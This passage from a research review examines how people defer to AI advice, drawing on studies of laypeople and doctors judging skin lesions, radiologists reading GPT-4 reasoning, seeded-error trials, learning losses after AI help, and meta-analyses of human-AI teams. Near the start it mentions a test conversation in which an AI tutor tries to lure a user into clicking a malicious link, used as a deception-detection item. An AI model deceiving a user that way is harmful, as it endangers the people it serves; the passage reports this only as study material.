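The subtask group did not show the same asymmetry, and Xu and colleagues suggest this is because its members never saw the model's answers. But by their own description, the interface displayed a proposed answer beside each subtask. The model also wrote the final answer, so the accuracy figures don't directly measure whether people deferred. On the reading questions, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the model did nearly all the work. People had to answer only about one in 200 subtasks, and the final accuracy exactly matched the model's own score.

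Subtasks worked best on questions that divided naturally into separate facts to look up, such as which politician took up a post in the year of two other events. On the 17 questions about deception, the final answer was always wrong, although guessing yes or no should have got about half of them right. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The model split the question about this conversation into ten subtasks on matters such as weeds and keeping cats away, and none covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

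This failure may explain why the asymmetry disappeared. Fourteen of the 46 questions that the model normally got right were about deception, and the subtask group scored zero on them. The published figures imply that the group answered about 52% of the other 32 correctly, compared with between 35% and 45% for people without assistance. On questions the model got wrong, the group still gained almost nothing.

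## Explained diagnoses for doctors and laypeople

Doctors should be harder to mislead with a persuasive explanation than most of the people in the experiments so far, because they can check it against years of training. But expertise did not visibly protect the MIT Solve evaluators, and people who knew more about Benk and Miller's word puzzles didn't have a different threshold for saying yes.

Part of the difficulty is that "expertise" can mean three things. Suppose an AI looks at a photograph of a rash and explains why it is probably eczema. A doctor might doubt this for any of the following reasons:

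- She knows the disease, and sees that the rash lacks the scaling that the explanation describes.
- She knows the AI, and has learned that it makes more mistakes on dark skin like this patient's.
- She knows the patient, who has just told her that he removed a tick from the same spot last week, which suggests Lyme disease.

A doctor can use her knowledge of the disease to check the AI's explanation, and her knowledge of the AI to decide how far to trust the explanation before she reads it. The patient may also have told her something that shows the explanation is wrong, even if it describes everything in the photograph accurately.

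### Laypeople judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared laypeople with doctors in two experiments run in 2024. *Nature Medicine* published the work on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training had a short tutorial on the warning signs of melanoma, then decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers' own image model was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, three similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. The researchers asked GPT-4V to explain the image model's diagnosis whether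 or not it was right.

| Shown to laypeople | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations made both the benefit and the harm about one and a half times as large as a bare prediction did. This would happen if people followed the AI more often without getting better at judging when to follow it.

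Because the AI was right so often, written explanations still had the highest average gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. However, the averages for the four formats did not differ reliably. If people behaved the same way with a worse AI, written explanations would keep their lead until its accuracy fell below about 58%. But average accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm equally. Across all formats, the AI raised accuracy on harmless moles by about 11 points, which implies a gain of only about 1 point on melanomas.

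The explanations rarely invented symptoms. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a real warning sign, and this mole could be seen as asymmetric. A participant who had just finished the tutorial would have recognised the rule but had little idea how strictly dermatologists apply it.

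People also had trouble telling good explanations from bad ones. When three dermatologists had rated an explanation poor, correct advice helped people 12 points more if the explanation was text than if it was a heat map. Similarly, an MIT study described by Digital Health Insights found that laypeople who didn't know whether AI or doctors had written medical answers preferred the AI's, even when the AI's were inaccurate.

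### Doctors naming skin diseases

In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors did a much harder task. They saw 12 photographs and typed as many as three diagnoses for each. Most of the photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea or a rare skin lymphoma. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that accuracy improved by 17.7% with written explanations and 25.8% with predictions alone. These figures are percentage-point gains in how often the doctors' first diagnosis was right, not the laypeople's. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, writes that clinicians did best with only a prediction. That is true of the averages, but the 8.1-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268).

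When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed with any format. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that doctors check an explanation against what they already know, whereas laypeople use it to form an opinion. That may be right, but the experiment is a weak test of it. Working alone, the doctors put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have deferred completely without lowering her score.

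The doctors also often failed to follow the AI when it was right. With its help, their first diagnosis was correct about 33% of the time, but it would have been correct about 79% of the time if they had copied the AI's answer. They included the right diagnosis among their three answers about 60% of the time, so many of them seem to have listed the AI's suggestion below their own. Their apparent resistance to bad advice was probably due in part to a general reluctance to put the AI's answer first.

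The two groups did such different tasks that their results aren't directly comparable, so Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. The students were more likely to be "deferential" (p = 0.037), which the researchers defined as getting no case right when the AI was wrong. This definition includes people who are simply bad at the task. If the AI's errors fell on cases of ordinary difficulty, a doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three in four chance of counting as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people did worse before they saw any advice.

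One clear benefit of written explanations was that doctors' confidence better predicted whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI (p = 0.018). This could matter in practice even if doctors' first guesses are no better, because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can order a biopsy or refer the patient to a dermatologist.

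Doctors may also defer more if they see the AI's answer before giving their own. When they saw its answer and written explanation first, the share who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher, but final accuracy was about the same in either order.

### Radiologists who read the reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that specialists can use an explanation. In the study, 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, diagnosed 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.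 The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in.

| Shown to radiologists | GPT-4's accuracy | Gain over no AI | Followed GPT-4 when right | Followed GPT-4 when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges show how the rates varied depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. For the list, the table counts only the top-ranked diagnosis.

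Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis (p = 0.040). Most of the advantage seems to have come from accepting more right answers. The two groups followed wrong advice about equally often, whereas the laypeople judging moles accepted more wrong answers when they saw the reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this when reasoning is compared with the ranked list, but not with a plain diagnosis.

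Another part of the advantage came from GPT-4 itself, which got one more case right when it wrote out its reasoning. The reasoning group was still ahead after controlling statistically for the model's correctness (p = 0.016). But the advantage was no longer reliable when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Accuracy on those cases was 94% with reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with a plain diagnosis. With only 23 to 30 radiologists in each group, a few unusually good ones could also have affected the results.

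The poor result for the list is surprising, since doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. GPT-4's first choice was also wrong more often in this format, and the extra mistakes may have been ones that radiologists would have made on their own.

Other studies of specialists also suggest that domain knowledge helps, though not enough to rely on. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when the AI also gave explanations. With the explanations, 34 improved and 20 got worse. In Dratsch's mammography experiment, only the very experienced radiologists were somewhat protected from wrong suggestions. Moderately experienced ones lost almost as much accuracy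 as inexperienced ones, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. All the radiologists had first seen ten correct suggestions, which established the system's credibility.

### Doctors trained to expect mistakes

Doctors who know a lot about medicine can also know very little about language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues found that doctors with access to a language model scored barely higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors without it (a median of 76% versus 74%). The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Training might help doctors take more of a model's good advice, but it should also help them reject bad advice.

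*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

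Three reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Correct advice | Errors in half the advice | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). They are averages over all six cases, so if the errors did no harm in the three cases with correct advice, they lowered doctors' reasoning scores by about 28 points in the other three.

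Not all of this loss is over-reliance, because the comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice. A doctor who learned from every right recommendation and rejected every wrong one would still score lower in the group with errors, because she would get useful help on only three cases instead of six. A third group without ChatGPT would show how much of the gap came from harmful advice and how much from missing help. The trial does show that wrong advice can still do harm after 20 hours of training, but it included no untrained doctors, so the course may have prevented a larger loss or done nothing.

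In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) varied what doctors knew about the AI's reliability. They gave 72 doctors trained in using AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light colour and a rating averaged from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

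This is encouraging, but the two kinds of information probably work differently. A benchmark score is the same for every case, so it can change how much a doctor trusts ChatGPT overall but doesn't help her identify which recommendations to doubt. The traffic light does, but it is also a second opinion from three other AIs. A doctor who simply deferred to the light instead of ChatGPT would improve as long as the light was usually right. Seeding errors in the light as well would show whether she was reasoning about the cases or only deferring to it.

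### Mistakes doctors would have made anyway

A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as an AI may have reached it independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, could estimate how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, while an AI assistant listened to each one and produced possible diagnoses with brief rationales. The software showed these to the doctor in 140 consultations and hid them in the other 120.

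| AI's main suggestion | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it when visible | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 56.9% | 40.4% |
| Right | 82% | 64% |

The second row is calculated from the published counts. Doctors who saw a wrong suggestion agreed with it 57% of the time, but apparently about 40 points of that agreement would have occurred anyway. A study without the hidden suggestions would have reported the full 57% as doctors following bad advice. The remaining difference of about 17 points could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Seeing a correct suggestion raised agreement by a similar amount, about 18 points, so there is no sign that these doctors followed the AI selectively.

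The assistant still helped overall, because it was right more often than wrong. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their three answers 74.6% of the time with it and 62.3% without it (p = 0.01). The cases were deliberately difficult, the doctors working alone couldn't look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

The doctors who did worst alone gained about 35 points, while those who did best gained nothing measurable. This fits the idea that people with more domain knowledge need the AI less. But the researchers judged each doctor's ability from roughly ten unassisted consultations, so some "weak" doctors were probably just unlucky with their cases and would have improved anyway.

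### What only the patient or doctor knows

None of these trials varied the third kind of expertise, having information the AI lacks. The skin photographs came without a medical history, the radiologists and GPT-4 had the same scans and descriptions, and the assistant in Madrid heard the same conversation as the doctor. Doctors could therefore beat the AI only by interpreting the same information better, which is probably where they can add the least to a good model.

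In a real consultation, the doctor usually has more information about the patient than the AI does. Suppose a photograph alone makes eczema three times as likely as Lyme disease, and a recent tick bite is ten times as likely in a patient with Lyme disease as in one with eczema. The bite changes the odds from 3 to 1 in favor of eczema to 10 to 3 in favor of Lyme disease. The doctor can therefore reject the AI's answer without finding any fault in its explanation. But she has to remember the bite while reading a fluent account of eczema, and after reading the AI's reasoning, participants in the résumé experiment made slightly less use of information that only they had.

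*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which doctors saw real patients, which is closer to ordinary practice. Some of the doctors received a chatbot's report before the consultation. The researchers trained software to distinguish these doctors' notes from those of doctors without a report, and it did about as well as guessing. They call this compelling evidence that doctors didn't simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if doctors did adopt them and the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions the doctors would have reached on their own. The reports contained no deliberate errors, so the trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

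Laypeople have private information too. The participants who judged moles were looking at photographs of strangers, while someone worried about her own mole knows whether it has grown or changed colour since last year. Such changes are among the main warning signs of melanoma, and she knows more about them than the AI does and, until she mentions them, more than her doctor. A fairer test would give doctors and laypeople a history that the AI hadn't seen, show them a convincing explanation of the wrong diagnosis, and count how often they used the history to reject that diagnosis.

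## Performance after the assistance ends

Most of the scores so far come from people who could see an AI's output. When people face new problems without the AI, they have no output to copy, so their scores depend on what they knew before, what they have learned and how hard they try.

### How an unaided test works

In a careful study, everyone first solves a few problems alone as a baseline, which shows whether the groups started out equal. A randomly chosen group then practises with the AI while a control group practises without it, and everyone finishes with an unaided test.

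The control group matters because people improve with practice. Suppose everyone scores 60% at first. After practice, those who used the AI score 65% and those who worked alone score 75%. The AI group has improved, but by 10 points less than it would have without the AI.

The test problems have to be new, or people can remember the AI's answers. Losing a helpful tool may also annoy people enough that they try less, regardless of what they have learned, so a careful study takes something away from the control group too.

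### Fractions and reading

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 Americans for three experiments of this kind and analysed the results of 1,058. In two experiments, people solved fraction problems such as (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. In the third, they answered reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admission test.

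The AI groups had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the practice problems. Each problem was already loaded into it, so typing "answer?" was enough to get a solution. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Each session lasted about 13 to 15 minutes. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and people could skip any problem. The researchers treated skipping as a sign of low persistence.

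People with the AI solved more of the practice problems than the control group. The table shows how the two groups did on the three problems after the AI was removed. The effect size is the difference between the groups' averages, in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Solved: AI group vs control | Effect size | Skipped: AI group vs control | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% vs 74% | −0.45 | 20% vs 11% | 0.27 |
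| Fractions, second | 71% vs 77% | −0.20 | 10% vs 7% | 0.10 |
| Reading | 76% vs 89% | −0.42 | 8% vs 1% | 0.42 |

All of these differences are statistically reliable except the one in skipping in the second experiment (p = 0.24).

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. It had no baseline, and the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. People with the AI could pass by copying its answers, so the researchers kept 97% of the AI group but only 74% of the control group, which probably lost its weakest members.

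The second experiment fixed this with three baseline problems that everyone solved alone. Its control group also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions they had already seen and disappeared before the test. With these changes, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The 6-point gap is the most trustworthy estimate for fractions, and it amounts to about one fewer correct answer for every six people. The reading experiment had a similar design, with test-taking tips in the control group's sidebar, but its baseline was a single multiple-choice question.

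Giving up explains only part of the lower scores. In each experiment, the increase in skipped problems was about half as large as the decrease in solved problems, so about half of the decrease would remain even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped.

Missed practice probably explains some of that remainder, and the study's design may have added to it. Participants who submitted a wrong answer saw the correct solution, and the control group saw more of these corrections because it made more mistakes during practice. One of the three fraction problems in the test also exactly repeated a practice problem, which favours people who had worked through it themselves.

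Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. They also suggest that people who rarely struggle with a problem never find out what they can do. The experiments didn't test either idea. They also don't show whether the harm lasts, because the researchers tested people immediately after removing the AI.

### Asking for answers or asking for hints

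After the second fraction experiment, people in the AI group said how they had mainly used the assistant.

| Main use of the AI | Share of AI group | Solved in test | Skipped in test | Change in solve rate from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 61% | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| Hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| None | 12% | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Control group | – | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

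People who asked for answers did worse than everyone else, while people who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. This suggests that hints avoid the harm, but not that they teach people more than working alone does.

But people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed from the start. In the table, people who ignored the AI scored 12 points higher than the control group, although both had practised without its help. Those who ignored it were probably more able or more diligent in ways that didn't show up on three easy baseline problems. The same could be true, to a lesser extent, of people who asked for hints.

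Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found a similar pattern in puzzles from the board games Connect Four and Othello. The researchers gave the assistant the best next move every time, so the quality of its advice hardly varied, but players could ask for the move or discuss the position. Players who explained their own thinking to the assistant tended to do better later without its help (a correlation of 0.36), and players who asked for solutions tended to do worse (−0.22). These are also only correlations, and a player who already understands the game has more thoughts to explain.

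A trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students provides better evidence for hints. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised students' scores in maths practice by 48% but lowered their scores in a later unaided exam by 17%. Liu and colleagues report that a version designed to act as a tutor reduced this harm. The trial's researchers decided which students got which version, so differences between the students are less likely to explain the result.

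### Results that don't show a loss

People who use AI help don't always perform worse once it ends. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem in a reply to their boss. Those with an AI assistant wrote much better replies. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the problem without AI, and the people who had used it did no worse than the others. Among participants with less education, those who had used AI did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations.

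This is limited evidence of learning because the follow-up asked about the same problem. Someone who had read the AI's diagnosis could repeat it without being able to diagnose another company's problem. The result does show that many people took in what the AI wrote. Heavy AI users who also put sustained effort into the task did much better in the follow-up than those who didn't. Participants could also earn about $18 for good work, which may have kept them trying after the assistant was gone, whereas Liu's participants were paid the same regardless of performance.

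Evidence about professionals is more limited. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. They may have lost some skill, but other things could have changed over the same period, such as which patients they examined without AI. The paper also cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues that found no later loss of skill and no learning.

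### Explaining why the AI disagrees with a likely choice

People may learn little from copying an AI's answers, but they might learn more from a better explanation. An ordinary explanation lists reasons for the AI's recommendation, many of which the user may already know. A contrastive explanation gives reasons why the recommendation is better than a particular alternative, and should be most useful when the user had that alternative in mind.

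Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built a system that predicts which option a user would choose, without asking them. Participants had to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. For Natalie, a 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI recommended Pilates, but the system predicted that many people would choose resistance training.

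To make such predictions, the researchers asked 20 people to choose exercises without AI. Each choice implies that the person preferred one exercise to the six others, so 100 choices gave 600 comparisons. A simple model used these to estimate how much weight laypeople give to considerations such as intensity, goals and personal preferences. A second model learned an expert's weights in the same way. Each model then gives every exercise a weighted total based on how well it suits the person on each consideration, like the totals for the two suppliers in the earlier matrix. The numbers below are made up to show how the two models can disagree.

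| Exercise | Muscle | Flexibility | Total with lay weights (2 and 1) | Total with expert weights (1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance training | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Pilates | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The system then compares the two exercises using the expert's weights. Pilates loses 2 points on muscle and gains 4 on flexibility. GPT-4 turns this into an explanation that resistance training may build more muscle but Pilates does more for flexibility. It leaves out considerations on which the two exercises are equal.

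The system actually predicts the most likely mistake. When the lay model's first choice matches the AI's recommendation, the system uses the lay model's second choice. This happened for 60% of the characters in one check, so the claim that "many people" would choose the alternative could be misleading.

In the experiment, 628 participants made five decisions alone, then 14 with their assigned form of support, then five more alone. The AI was right on 10 of the 14. The table shows scores on the last five decisions, adjusted for scores on the first five.

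| Support during the 14 decisions | Later unaided accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own earlier choice | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% |

People who saw contrasts with the predicted choice scored 8 percentage points higher than people who saw ordinary explanations, or 0.4 more correct answers out of five (effect size 0.35, p = 0.02). They also outscored people who saw random alternatives, but that difference was less certain (p = 0.09), so some of the benefit may come from comparing any two options.

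The 15-point gain over people without AI warrants more caution. The researchers excluded people who scored close to chance from the groups with AI but not from the group without it, which may have widened the gap. People without AI also had no explanations to learn from, whereas Liu and colleagues showed their control group the correct solution after each mistake. Practising alone is a much stronger comparison when people receive corrections, which may be one reason why AI support looks helpful in one study and harmful in the other.

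People who saw contrastive explanations followed 58% of the AI's wrong recommendations, the same share as people who saw ordinary explanations. In those cases, the AI recommended a mistake people were likely to make and contrasted it with an even worse option, so the comparison did not help them find the right one. People can therefore learn from an assistant's reasons and still defer to it when it is wrong.

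### Asking people whether they think less

Buçinca and colleagues also found no correlation between how much people learned and how competent they felt, which is a reason for caution about studies that ask people how AI affects their thinking. The best-known such study, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Respondents described 936 real tasks, such as writing a report or checking code, and said whether they had thought critically during each.

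Respondents reported thinking critically for 59% of the tasks. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking, while each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task was associated with about 30% higher odds. For most tasks, respondents also said that the AI had reduced the effort of activities such as analysing a problem or evaluating the result.

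These answers show where people say they check AI output and why they sometimes don't, with many mentioning a lack of time or knowledge. But the answers can't show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. Someone who asks an AI to tidy up routine meeting notes may trust it and think little because the task is easy. Thinking critically may also lower people's trust in AI, because they find more of its mistakes.

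Lower effort is just as hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues point out that people may be thinking just as much but with better support, handing the thinking to the AI, thinking less overall, or confusing the effort of the whole task with the effort of thinking critically. People also can't report an assumption they failed to notice. A worker who overlooks a false figure in an AI's report may sincerely say she read it critically.

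Al-Sibai (2025) covered the survey for the news site Futurism under the headline *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills*. The survey didn't measure anyone's skills. To show that skills had declined, researchers would have to test workers without AI at least twice and compare them with similar workers who had used it less.

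## Conditions that shift the outcome

Results conflict throughout the research on AI assistance. For example, contrastive explanations improved people's ability to choose exercises on their own, but people given access to GPT-5 became worse at fractions. Meta-analyses, which combine many studies into one estimate, show the average effect and which conditions are associated with better results.

### What happens on average

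*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so none tested today's assistants. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI vs person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI vs the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
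| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did not beat whichever of the two was better alone. Much depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one study, people used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. At classifying photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, more than either managed alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to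 trust the AI.

AI has improved a lot since 2023, so more decisions now probably resemble the hotel reviews, but complementarity still occurs. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant doesn't respond. Reviewers using the assistant generally did better than reviewers alone or the assistant alone. They caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones.

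Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no measurable difference. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, reviewed 27 articles and found a small benefit of 0.09 standard deviations over AI support without explanations. If people's scores typically vary by 12 percentage points, that is about one percentage point. The benefit was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias. In those with the lowest, it was only 0.05, which could be due to chance. The benefit didn't depend reliably on whether the explanation highlighted influential features, showed similar cases or described what would change the prediction.

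This average could hide larger effects in opposite directions, like those on laypeople judging moles. Haag's categories also come from older explanation methods, so the estimate may not apply to the rationales that language models write.

Whether explanations help may depend on feedback. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. When participants saw explanations and learned the right answer after each case, people working with AI outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they did 0.31 worse. This may be because feedback teaches people that a wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation.

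However, only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback, and none compared people who got it with people who didn't. The gain of 0.30 could also be due to chance. In the experiment with neutral and persuasive explanations, participants learned the right answer after every decision, but the explanations made no measurable difference to accuracy.

### Whether judging first helps

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's recommendation was one of the forcing functions that reduced over-reliance on meal suggestions in a 2021 study, but later results are less encouraging.

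In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked about 300 people to imagine working in a student support office and predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also made predictions and was wrong about four of the students. Half the participants answered before they saw each AI prediction, and the others saw it immediately.

People who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had about 1.6 times the odds of ending up with the AI's answer when it was wrong, compared with people who saw the prediction immediately (p = 0.001). If people who saw the predictions immediately had ended up with the AI's answer in half of the cases it got wrong, those who answered first would have done so in about 61%. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already thought about a case were more open to the AI's view of it. Everyone saw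 the same four mistakes and earned the same fee regardless of accuracy, so the effect might differ with other mistakes or incentives. But the experiment does not support the idea that answering first reduces over-reliance.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a result can arise. In one of its experiments, 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, the AI's answer appeared with the photographs. In another, people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. The percentages below are derived from the published figures and cover only the cases where the AI was wrong.

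| Outcome when the AI was wrong | Advice with the photographs | Advice after a conflicting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person made the same mistake before any advice | – | 26% |
| Person switched to the AI's answer | – | 12% |
| Final answer matched the AI's | 28% | 38% |

Answering before seeing the AI's answer seems to cut over-reliance from 28% to 12% if over-reliance means switching to a wrong answer, but raises it from 28% to 38% if it means ending up with the AI's wrong answer. The second comparison is fairer because the 28% includes people who would have made the mistake anyway. These percentages are rough because each person saw only three wrong answers per condition.

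When people who answered before seeing the AI's advice disagreed with it, they switched to the AI's answer about 59% of the time if it was right and 16% if it was wrong. Answering first gives people two ways to reach the AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong, since they can come up with it themselves or switch to it later. They ended up rejecting 4% of the AI's right answers, compared with 6% when the advice appeared immediately, and overall accuracy was about the same.

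The number of options also matters because, when there are only two, a person who is wrong when the AI is wrong must have given the same answer as the AI. This is the case when judging whether two photographs match, but someone looking for the ingredient with the most carbohydrates can make a different mistake from the AI's. This may partly explain the conflicting results, since the meal task had several possible answers and the student and face tasks had two.

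*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* found that answering first made trainee teachers less susceptible to misleading advice. The researchers think that already having a plan may have helped the teachers notice conflicts with the evidence, though they didn't measure this. Like Schoeffer and colleagues, they worry that people could anchor on their first answer. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment in which veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often. Agreeing less would help only if the radiologists mainly rejected the AI's mistakes.

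Doctors who give their opinion first can also influence the AI. Everett, Bunning and Chen's *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* reports a trial in which 70 clinicians worked with a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when they gave theirs first, and 75% with traditional resources. *From Tool to Teammate*, a preprint about the same trial, found that in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the clinician's 48% of the time when it went second and 3% when it went first. So when the AI seems to confirm a clinician's diagnosis independently, it may only be repeating what she told it.

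An organisation could avoid both kinds of influence by keeping the judgments separate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a method in which a person and an AI answer independently, and a human tiebreaker decides when they disagree. This worked better than giving a person the AI's advice. People who received advice were poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice and followed too little of it overall.

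Suppose the first person and the tiebreaker are each right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The first person and the AI are both right in 56% of cases and disagree in 38%, so the expected accuracy is

0.56 + 0.38 × 0.70 = 82.6%.

Using a tiebreaker is slightly more accurate than using the AI alone, but it takes a second person's time in more than a third of cases. If the tiebreaker is right only 60% of the time, accuracy falls to 78.8%, and the organisation would do better to use the AI's answers.

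### Putting the summary before or after the evidence

People can also form a first impression from the AI itself. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people descriptions of four Amazon products. Participants then read an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in random order. At each stage, they rated the product and said how likely they were to buy it for a friend.

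The researchers rewrote some summaries to reverse their meaning, for example by describing a camera's fast autofocus as slow. Negative summaries changed people's views more than positive ones. Summaries had more influence when people read them before the reviews, but the reviews had about the same influence in either order. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

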